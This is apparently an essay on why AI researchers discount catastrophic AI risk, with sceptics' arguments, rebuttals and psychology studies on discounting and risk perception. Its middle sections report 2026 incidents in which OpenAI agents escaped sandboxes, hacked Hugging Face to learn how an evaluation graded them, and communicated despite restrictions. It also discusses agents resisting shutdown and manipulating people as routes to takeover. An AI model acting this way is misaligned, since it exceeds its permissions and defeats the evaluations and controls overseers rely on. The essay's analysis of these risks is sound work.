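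In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a fuller version of this objection. They accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence might arrive, then asked how it could kill everyone. Species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment. But AI systems get their energy, chips and data centres from people, so a superintelligent one would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Richards and colleagues call each major step towards such an economy a "checkpoint", where people could notice the danger and intervene.

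Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He regards that desire as a product of human evolution, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a report on the French site Developpez.

Instrumental convergence is the standard reply to LeCun. A system that doesn't want power for its own sake may still resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) answer the point about checkpoints. They agree that people will have chances to intervene, but trust only those that come before superintelligence exists. After that, they argue, the system could make money on financial markets or persuade people to help it. Richards and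 colleagues had foreseen this objection and proposed that people learn to resist manipulation by AI much as they learn to spot phishing emails.

The reply by Swoboda and colleagues relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If a system is better than people at almost everything, including persuasion, it will outwit them. The reply does not address El Louadi's doubt about whether such a system will appear.

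Another reply is that AI could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues describe a second path to extinction, in which a small group uses AI to design a pathogen. Richards and colleagues themselves call mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI "a real possibility". Rejecting the three-step chain therefore justifies a low estimate only for the superintelligence scenario, and other catastrophes need their own estimates.

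### Waiting for the actual system

Andrew Ng argued in 2015 that working on the problem of evil machines was not yet productive, however likely they were. LeCun made a similar point in 2024, after a researcher who had left OpenAI wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. According to the Romanian report *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, LeCun replied that someone first needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

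Engineering history gives this view some support. Aircraft, cars and nuclear plants became safer because engineers kept improving real machines, often after accidents, as the Developpez report notes. Work on preventing jet-engine failures would probably have been wasted in 1850, before jet engines existed.

But engineers can learn from a crash only if people are still alive to investigate it. Swoboda and colleagues stress that humanity would probably get only one chance to handle a dangerous superintelligence correctly.

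Events have also weakened the objection, because engineers who were waiting for a real system to work on can now study AI agents that evade restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, believe that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents will require new research.

LeCun could answer that today's language models are the wrong systems to study, because he expects a different kind of AI, built on "world models", to replace them. His company, AMI Labs, is developing this kind of AI. If he is right, research on the inner workings of language models may become obsolete. Methods of isolating agents, limiting their permissions and recording their actions would probably stay useful longer, since they depend less on how the agent works.

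### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take AI more seriously than LeCun does, but they doubt that it will transform the world suddenly. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are still "normal" in their sense. They object to treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their thesis that a technology's benefits and harms come mainly when people deploy it, so companies, regulators and users have many opportunities to shape the outcome.

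In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad that people were researching them. But he expects capable models to take decades to affect the world, because he sees many bottlenecks along the way. He and Kapoor would rather build defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses, than treat every uncontrolled agent as a potential catastrophe.

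The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

They argue that the incidents also support another part of their theory, the continuity hypothesis. They say the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because investigators learn only about misbehaviour that agents failed to hide, but it does show that at least some warnings came before a disaster.

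### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics have limited time. They worry, for example, that rules against openly releasing AI models, meant to prevent a rogue system, could make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolise it.

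In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make an argument about money, citing the 336 million dollars that Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, directed to AI safety research. They also object that when some advocates multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result will outweigh any injustice to people alive today.

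Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the first and third experiments, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely such outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

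Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, but the 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Across all groups in that experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded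 that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

These experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, not what funders or legislators do. A participant can rate every harm as serious, but a research council with a fixed budget has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

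Swoboda and colleagues looked for such effects in politics and found little sign of them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is only one politician's record, and one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Loi and colleagues' funding figure is also inconclusive, because it does not show whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

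Only 3 per cent of researchers in the UCL survey named extinction as their greatest worry, so it does not dominate their own concerns. The crowding-out argument is also a poor excuse for doing nothing. It could justify studying biased hiring software instead of rogue agents, but not spending all one's time on new product features.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Many researchers assume that things will go well unless strong evidence shows otherwise. This is often sensible, because people can imagine more disasters than they can prepare for. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising the risk of extinction from AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. They ask why people who find extinction plausible don't call for an immediate end to AI research. They also note that governments spend little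 on deflecting asteroids because a large strike is so unlikely.

The comparison works only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny. For someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1 per cent, the expected toll is about 80 million people now alive, even without counting future generations or assuming infinite stakes. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, similarly argues that the worse a potential disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He applies this principle to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why they shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks.

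Price's principle doesn't justify every precaution, because some cost far more than others. In simple terms, a precaution is worth its cost when

p × H × f > C

where p and H are again the probability and size of the harm, f is the share of the risk that the precaution removes and C is its cost. Take a possible loss of 1 billion dollars and a precaution that would halve the risk. If it is a safety test that costs 100,000 dollars, it is worth running when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. If it is a delay that costs 100 million dollars, the chance has to be above 1 in 5.

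Sceptics may reply that nobody knows p. In the title of a 2024 essay, which they list in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor called estimates of existential risk too unreliable to guide policy. Loi and colleagues object that surveys of experts collect personal judgements about unprecedented events. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they apply equally to confident estimates near zero. Uncertainty strengthens the case for cheap measures that also produce information, such as testing whether an agent obeys its limits, and weakens the case for expensive or coercive ones. The burden of proof should therefore be heavier for more expensive or coercive proposals, and anyone who wants to skip a cheap test should have to explain why.

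Part of the dispute comes from confusing precautions with forecasts. Preparing for a bad outcome does not mean expecting it. Pilots carry reserve fuel even when they expect to land on time.

### Telling a reasoned estimate from neglect

Researchers who have reasoned their way to a low estimate can name the event they consider unlikely, the step in the argument they reject, and what would change their minds. Richards and colleagues meet this standard, since they listed developments that would make them worry, including full automation of the supply chains that AI depends on and autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Narayanan meets it too. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, he said that his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, the process behind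 Good's intelligence explosion.

Naming a warning sign helps little unless someone watches for it. A researcher who says she would worry if agents hid their actions should support tests for this, or at least read the results. If the sign appears and she replaces it with a more distant one, the reason she first gave probably wasn't what kept her estimate of the risk low.

Forty-two per cent of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about. They may have had good reasons, but the statement leaves out how long preparation would take. If AGI is twenty years off and reliable safeguards take fifteen years to develop, the work has to begin within five.

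Researchers can't study every risk themselves, and relying on experts is usually reasonable, but experts on AI risk disagree too much to support a confident dismissal. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading figures such as Hinton and LeCun differ so widely in their assessments that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

### How sceptics answered the events of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position the most. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures against loss of control, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They still think extra money would do more good if spent on controlling agents than on trying to give them the right goals.

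Other critics objected to how people described the incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. But people who reject the word can still worry about what the agents did, and the same article's headline describes researchers as increasingly concerned and calling for a slowdown.

LeCun did not change his view after the attack on Hugging Face. In June, before the attack, he had said that blocking an AI tool because it seemed too dangerous was medieval obscurantism, according to Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an opinion column about an interview he gave to Fortune, reports that he was still not worried at all about extinction and had "zero" concerns about the recent incidents. He said that OpenAI's agents did exactly what people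 had asked them to do, and that their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were leaky and horribly designed. El Destape's *Está delirando* adds that he thought better security could have prevented the problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that many cybersecurity practitioners also blame poor precautions. So does the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who held OpenAI's management responsible. Perfil's columnist observes that Bessent inferred from this diagnosis that companies must answer for such attacks, while LeCun inferred from it that there was nothing to fear.

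LeCun's diagnosis is plausible, but it is less reassuring than he suggests. Norbert Wiener's bottle factory also did exactly what its owner had asked, and it ruined him. Some of what the agents did is also hard to call obedience. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, and that OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions.

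Swoboda and colleagues had already objected to blaming people for everything that goes wrong with AI. Almost any technological failure can be traced to a human mistake, so finding one reveals little about how dangerous the technology is. To prevent the mistake, engineers still need to know what a badly contained agent might do. LeCun's explanation is at least testable, because if leaky sandboxes are the whole problem, the escapes should stop once companies build good ones.

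## Which habits of judgement make distant risks count for less?

People can discount a distant risk without having an argument against it. They may care less about harm that comes later, judge danger by their own uneventful careers, picture remote events too vaguely to act on them, or believe whatever lets them carry on with their work. Psychologists and economists have tested these habits mostly on students choosing between sums of money and on members of the public thinking about the climate. Hardly any of the research concerns AI researchers, so applying it to them is largely inference. People with these habits may still be right that a risk is low, even if they judged it carelessly.

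### Why people promise safety work and then skip it

Economists traditionally assume that people who value later outcomes less do so exponentially:

V = A·exp(−rD)

Here A is the size of an outcome, D the delay before it in years, r the yearly discount rate and V the value a person gives it today. The equation is the time factor from the earlier formula for W, written for continuous compounding. Each extra year of delay removes the same share of the remaining value.

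Actual choices often fit hyperbolic discounting better:

V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where k controls how steeply the value falls. With k = 1 a year, an outcome loses half its value in the first year of delay, but only about 9 per cent when the delay grows from nine years to ten.

*Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the pattern with an experiment that the economist Richard Thaler published in 1981. He asked students how much they would want later in place of 15 dollars now. The median answers were 30 dollars after three months, 60 after a year and 100 after three years. These correspond to exponential discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent a year, so no single rate fits them. Thaler had only 20 usable responses, but many later experiments also found that a constant rate fits people's choices badly.

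Hyperbolic discounting can make people break their own promises. Take the engineer who had no time on Thursday to help test whether her company's agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose that 100 hours of such work would prevent a problem that will otherwise take 300 hours of her time four years later, and that her k is 1. If she has to do the work today, it counts for the full 100, while the later 300 hours count for only 300 ÷ 5 = 60, so she skips it. If her manager asks her to schedule it for five years from now, the work counts for 100 ÷ 6 = 16.7 and the 300 hours, now nine years away, count for 300 ÷ 10 = 30, so she promises to do it. When the date arrives, the values are 100 and 60 again, and she skips the work.

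The table compares her with a colleague who discounts exponentially at r = 0.4, a rate that gives the loss almost the same weight today.

| Work is due | Hyperbolic, k = 1: cost and loss | Her choice | Exponential, r = 0.4: cost and loss | Colleague's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 and 60 | Skip | 100 and 61 | Skip |
| In one year | 50 and 50 | Undecided | 67 and 41 | Skip |
| In five years | 16.7 and 30 | Promise | 13.5 and 8.2 | Refuse |

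The colleague never changes his mind. The loss always comes four years after the work, so the ratio of its value to the cost of the work is 3·exp(−4r), whatever the date of the work. He would do the work whenever it fell due if his discount rate r were below about 27 per cent a year, but above that rate he refuses at every date.

The engineer resembles the people who call AI risk important and do nothing about it. She means her promise when she makes it, and she would honestly report support in a survey about her plans. One way to check her sincerity is to ask her to commit while the work is still more than a year away, for example by letting her manager block out the hours. Someone who was only being polite would probably make an excuse.

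Hyperbolic discounting explains this kind of postponement better than it explains indifference to the far future. The engineer still gives an outcome thirty years away about 3 per cent of its full value, while her colleague gives it less than 0.001 per cent.

Other mechanisms could produce the same broken promise. Becker and colleagues cite research on coupons that take some effort to redeem, in which people seemed to discount the effort more than the reward, so redeeming the coupon looked attractive until the time came to do it. They also cite experiments in which the perceived length of a delay grew more slowly than its actual length. People who perceive time this way may discount at a constant rate over perceived time, and appear to discount hyperbolically only because the experimenter measures the delay in calendar years.

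### Software engineers and technical debt

Software engineers face choices like these whenever they deal with technical debt, meaning shortcuts in design or code that save time now but make later changes harder or even impossible. Becker and colleagues surveyed 33 developers at two large Greek software companies. The developers, who had about seven years' experience on average, imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule and deciding how to use the coming week. They could spend five days either building a feature planned for the next stage or adding a software library that offered no new functions but had a 60 per cent chance of saving work over the rest of the project.

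*Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues, 2019) reports how 33 developers weighed spending five days on a library against the time it could save later. Each developer wrote down the smallest saving that would make the library the better choice, first for a one-year project and then for projects of up to ten years. On average they required a saving of 8.3 days, though answers ranged from 1 day to 80, and most wanted a larger saving from a longer project. The median discount rate was about 70 per cent a year when the project grew from one year to two, and roughly 40 per cent when it grew from four to five, both far above ordinary interest rates. Three developers did not discount at all.

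The design leaves room for a more innocent explanation. The question was about savings "over the duration of the project", so a longer project also gave the library more time to pay off. Imagine a developer who is perfectly patient but expects the library to save ten days in each year of the project. She would write 10 for one year, 20 for two and 50 for five. The researchers' formula is

r = ln(F ÷ P) ÷ t

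where P is her answer for the one-year project, F her answer for a longer one and t the difference in length. It turns her answers into discount rates of 69 per cent for the two-year project and 40 per cent for the five-year one, very close to the medians that Fagerholm and colleagues give. The match may be a coincidence, but at least one participant did reason like this, writing that the library should repay its cost "at least over every year". Developers clearly want more from longer projects. How much of this comes from impatience is uncertain.

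Fagerholm and colleagues asked new groups the same question in March and April 2019, so their replication has the same ambiguity. They collected 129 usable responses, 13 of them from students, across 16 groups in six countries. Four of the five researchers who gathered the data had not worked on the original study. The pattern appeared again, with even more variation between people, and one answer reached 700 days.

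In the replication, Fagerholm and colleagues also looked for traits associated with patience. Age, years of work, formal training and the team's way of working made no detectable difference, but people with broader experience were more patient. The researchers measured breadth by asking participants which of seven areas they had been responsible for, including testing, maintenance and project management. They also gave each person a patience score, on which 9 means asking for the same saving however long the project lasts. The median was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for those with broad experience.

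Fagerholm and colleagues suggest that people who have held several roles find it easier to imagine later consequences for other people. An engineer who has maintained old code, for example, knows what problems a shortcut can cause five years later. But they checked five traits, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in ten. Companies may also give broad responsibilities to people who already plan ahead, or people with broad experience may have read the question differently.

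Discounting can also be sensible. Fagerholm and colleagues mention staff turnover, project cycles and incentives as good reasons for it, and they stress that their scenario has no correct answer. A developer who expects to leave within two years gains nothing personally from savings in the fifth year, though discounting those savings may still be bad for the company or for whoever inherits the code.

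### Twenty projects without a disaster

Engineers learn about many risks from their own work, which is a poor guide to rare failures. If each project has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure, about 67 per cent of engineers who have completed 20 projects (0.98^20) could truthfully report that they had never seen one. A hundred such engineers would still have seen about 40 failures between them.

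Twenty projects without a failure are weaker evidence of a low failure rate than they seem. Even if the rate were 14 per cent, an engineer would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all twenty without a failure.

Psychologists distinguish decisions from experience, which people base on outcomes they have seen, from decisions from description, which they base on stated probabilities. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two using 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice for real money.

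Students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who sampled the outcomes by pressing buttons chose as if rare events were less likely than they were. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the readers, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of the samplers. When the rare event was a gain, the options were a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 32 points and a 25 per cent chance of winning 3, and 64 per cent of the readers tried for the 32 points, compared with 12 per cent of the samplers. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

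Much of the difference came from small samples. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, and 78 per cent saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen fewer losses than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent outcomes also had more influence than earlier ones. The average payoffs from the second half of a student's button presses predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

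Psychologists still dispute whether anything else is involved. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap, since people who happen to miss the rare event can't be expected to weigh it correctly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. If small samples are the whole problem, shared records of failures should largely correct the underweighting, because each engineer can then draw on the experience of thousands. If people also underweight events they know about, records alone won't be enough.

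Hertwig and colleagues apply their finding to doctors and parents who disagree about a vaccine. Parents read that about 1 child in 14,000 will have a seizure. Doctors have the same statistic available, but most have also given the vaccine many times without ever seeing a seizure. A machine-learning engineer and a reader of AI forecasts may disagree for a similar reason. The engineer has watched hundreds of models fail harmlessly, while the reader has a published figure of 10 per cent. The experiments suggest that the engineer will give a rare disaster too little weight and the reader too much, so they don't show which of them is closer to the truth.

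Personal experience can't help people judge the risk of the most extreme outcomes, such as human extinction. Nobody has lived through one, and that would be true whether the yearly risk were one in a million or one in fifty. Lesser failures offer some guidance, although an engineer may count a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but didn't, as one more success. Because recent outcomes influence judgement, concern will probably also rise after an incident such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and fade during a quiet year, even if the underlying risk stays the same.

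### Does a danger have to feel close?

Psychological distance is how far away an event feels to a person. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) lists four dimensions: time, place, social relation and how hypothetical the event seems. An AI catastrophe can feel distant on all four, since it may happen decades from now, somewhere else and to strangers, or may never happen.

In *Temporal Construal*, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people picture events far in the future through a few abstract features and near ones through concrete, incidental details. An engineer thinking of 2040 might have "keep AI under human control" in mind, but when thinking of this Thursday she would picture forty test cases and a missed product demonstration.

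There is only weak evidence that people neglect distant dangers because those dangers feel remote, or that making a danger feel close will make people act. Many campaigners use this theory to argue that the second claim follows from the first.

*Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly. The team randomly assigned 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions to one of four experiments, which covered distance in time, distance in space, likelihood and social distance. Distance in time changed how abstractly people thought by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effect was 0.04 for distance in space, compared with 0.55 originally, and 0.03 for likelihood. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but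 this disappeared when the team corrected for a flaw in the answer options. The experiments measured abstraction rather than action, but they undermine the idea that distance leads people to neglect risks by making them think more abstractly.

Research on climate change provides the best evidence about action. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed opinion polls, correlational studies and experiments. Most people in the polls thought that climate change was happening now and nearby. Reynolds (2024) notes in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* that in one poll, 82 per cent of Europeans, 76 per cent of Americans and 98 per cent of Chinese respondents said that it affected their everyday lives. In a British poll, however, only 21 per cent said that they had already felt a significant impact.

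People who saw climate change as more distant did not reliably do less about it. Some studies found stronger support for climate policy among people who expected the worst effects to fall on others, especially in developing countries. The psychologist Ben Newell writes in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) that a review of 30 experimental studies found very little evidence that changing how distant climate change feels to people makes them act.

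Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) then combined the results of both kinds of study in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, using methods they had registered in advance. In 40 correlational studies with 36,305 participants, people who felt further from climate change did less about it, with a correlation of −0.24. In 34 experiments with 57,855 participants, attempts to make it feel closer had an effect of only 0.03. Distance therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in action in the correlational studies and less than 0.1 per cent in the experiments, calculated by squaring these figures.

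The contrast suggests that a risk often feels distant because people don't already care about it. Someone who cares about climate change reads about it, notices its effects in the local weather and comes to feel that it is close. Drawing an indifferent person's attention to a nearby flood does not give her that initial concern.

Weak experiments could also explain part of the contrast. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024) observe in *“Going the distance”?* that attempts to make climate change feel closer often fail, and an experiment that doesn't change how close it feels can't test the effect of that feeling. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that targeted several dimensions of distance at once had larger effects than those that targeted one, and effects on people's stated intentions could exceed 0.10 under the best conditions. A preprint with 3,055 participants in six countries, *Psychological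 interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, reports that reducing distance made people more willing to exert effort for the climate. Even so, the average across tens of thousands of participants is a better guide than the most favourable cases.

People may accept that a danger is near and still think it will harm someone else. *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* (University of Gothenburg, 2026) describes an analysis of 83 studies in which over 70,000 participants tended to rate their own climate risk below other people's. Becker and colleagues cite a related finding that developers more readily recommended fixing technical debt when the code belonged to another project. An AI engineer might likewise believe that agents are dangerous but that her own is an exception.

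The climate findings may transfer poorly to AI. Most people in the polls already thought that climate change was happening, so experimenters could do little to make it feel closer. Extinction by AI is still hypothetical, and many of Field's respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about. A vivid story could have more effect on them, and a 2026 experiment has tried using personalised scenarios in this way. But a detailed story can also make an event seem more likely than it is, and the wording of AI Impacts' question about failure to control AI may have had this effect.

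UNSW's Newell prefers to strengthen people's belief that they can act and that their actions will work. His advice fits Andrew Ng's remark that work on evil machines was not yet productive. An engineer who agrees with Ng needs to see a safety method that works on a system like hers, rather than a more frightening scenario.

### Believing what suits one's work

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. A researcher who enjoys her project may read a reassuring paper quickly but search a worrying one for flaws, and end up sincerely convinced that the worrying one is weak.

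The most direct evidence from the field comes from interviews with fifteen researchers and technologists, reported by Nathan and Hyams (2022) in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. About half worked in AI and the rest in biotechnology, and four-fifths worked in the United States. Each interview lasted between thirty and eighty minutes. Many of the interviewees showed what Nathan and Hyams call an engineering mindset, a strong preference for understanding and building things over thinking about how to govern them. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy at all, because he found it "boring and distressing".

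Boredom and distress are different obstacles. A bored researcher may turn to distant AI risks if someone makes them technically interesting, but a distressed researcher has a reason to avoid evidence that might make her feel worse, and more alarming evidence could make her more avoidant.

Another interviewee thought the joy of discovery was so powerful that scientists would find a reason to continue any line of research, however dangerous. He was describing motivated reasoning, but in other people. Nathan and Hyams noticed that interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions in a community that ignored such questions. A computer scientist said his peers knew somebody would have to build institutions to control AI, but thought of it as "somebody else's job". If many researchers privately care and each assumes that colleagues don't, the community will look more indifferent than its members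 are. We can't tell how common this is from fifteen interviews with a sample that wasn't meant to be representative.

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered experiments in which German citizens' attitudes towards AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas tested. AI researchers know far more about the technology than these participants did and have more at stake in it.

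Industry staff and academics gave similar answers about AI risk in both the UCL survey and Field's. If people were reluctant to see AI as dangerous mainly because their salaries depend on it, industry staff should worry less than academics. The similarity is therefore evidence against a purely financial explanation, but only weak evidence, because academics also have grants, reputations and years of training invested in AI.

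The same suspicion applies to people who are worried. Safety researchers' funding and standing depend on a belief in serious danger, and some have spent years defending that belief in public. An AI company may also benefit when people think its products are powerful enough to threaten the world. Because a critic can find a convenient motive for almost any position, pointing one out does little to show which side is right. Samuel had worked for IBM when he dismissed Wiener's fears, but that doesn't determine whether his argument about what a program can do was sound.

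### What researchers have measured in AI researchers

The surveys by Field and AI Impacts mostly recorded what AI researchers believe. Neither measured how steeply respondents discount the future or compared their estimates with the failures they had seen in their own careers. Nathan and Hyams asked AI researchers about their attitudes but did not test their reasoning. The nearest evidence on temporal discounting comes from software engineers, while that on decisions from experience and psychological distance comes from students and the public.

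These explanations make different predictions, so an AI laboratory could test them on its own staff. To look for hyperbolic discounting, it could ask a random half of its engineers for four hours' help with a safety test this week and the other half for four hours on a fixed date next year. If far more agree to the later date, and many of them withdraw as it approaches, postponement is part of the problem. Fewer engineers might also agree to help this week because they are already busy, so the laboratory would need to record how busy people were on both dates.

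To test for motivated reasoning, researchers could be asked to review two versions of a paper on whether AI agents conceal their actions, with identical methods but opposite results. Reviewers who find more faults in the method when the result is unwelcome are judging the conclusion. The test should include safety researchers, who might be just as critical of the reassuring version.

Decisions from experience are harder to test, because no laboratory should cause an incident to see how its staff react. However, many companies use a rota to decide which engineer responds when something breaks at night. When an agent misbehaves, the rota largely determines who deals with it directly and who only reads the report. A month after the incident, and again after a year, the company could ask both groups to estimate the chance of another one.

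## How do careers, competition and routine push distant risks aside?

An engineer with none of the mental habits described so far could still spend no time on catastrophic risk. Reviewers, managers and rival companies all influence what she works on, and they can steer her away from the subject without anyone deciding that the risk is small.

### How human-level AI became an embarrassing subject

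AI has been through several cycles of hype. In the 1960s prominent researchers promised machines as capable as people, and in the 1970s the British government cut funding for most university research on AI. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and then abandoned many of them. John Markoff recalled in the New York Times in 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

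In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 opinion piece, the AI professor David Krueger attributes his colleagues' lack of concern mainly to the field's culture and history. Before 2012 he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction, but he changed his mind after ten years in the field. In his account, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant.

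Krueger also told the AI news site Transformer that until recently most academics considered aligning AI with human values "very fringe". In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

These are personal recollections, and many come from Krueger, who is himself worried about extinction. Giving up on human-level AI may also have been good judgement. A researcher in 1995 who chose to work on speech recognition rather than speculate about superintelligence was probably using her time well. The stigma becomes a problem only if it outlasts the reasons for it, and it seems to be fading. In 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* still described AI safety as a "nascent research community" without an independent conference,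 although the main AI conferences regularly held workshops on the subject. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, grew roughly twentyfold in three years.

### What researchers can publish

Even when a research topic is respectable, researchers may not have time for it. Suppose a doctoral student has six months before a conference deadline. She could try to raise a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, or investigate whether AI agents hide their mistakes. If she gains two points on the benchmark, reviewers can see at once what she has achieved. The study of hidden mistakes has no agreed score, and she may spend half her time working out what counts as hiding. Even if she is worried about AI, she may sensibly choose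 the benchmark and plan to do the other study after she has a permanent job.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022), provides the best measurements of what the field values. It examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and found that authors mostly justified their work by qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible negative effects. The papers dated from 2008–09 and 2018–19, so newer ones may differ. The study also shows what successful papers contain, which is not quite the same as what reviewers reward, since authors may leave out harms simply because nobody asks about them.

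The preference for scores affects safety research too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, argues that narrow technical fixes stay popular partly because researchers can easily evaluate them with numbers. For example, researchers can easily publish a result showing that a filter blocks 98 per cent of harmful requests, but it is harder to find out whether a hospital that relies on the filter is safer, and doing so may take years.

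Universities also struggle to keep people who want to study the most capable models. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Many researchers also feel they have to join a company to work on state-of-the-art systems. Those who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to write for journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere.

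### A separate community

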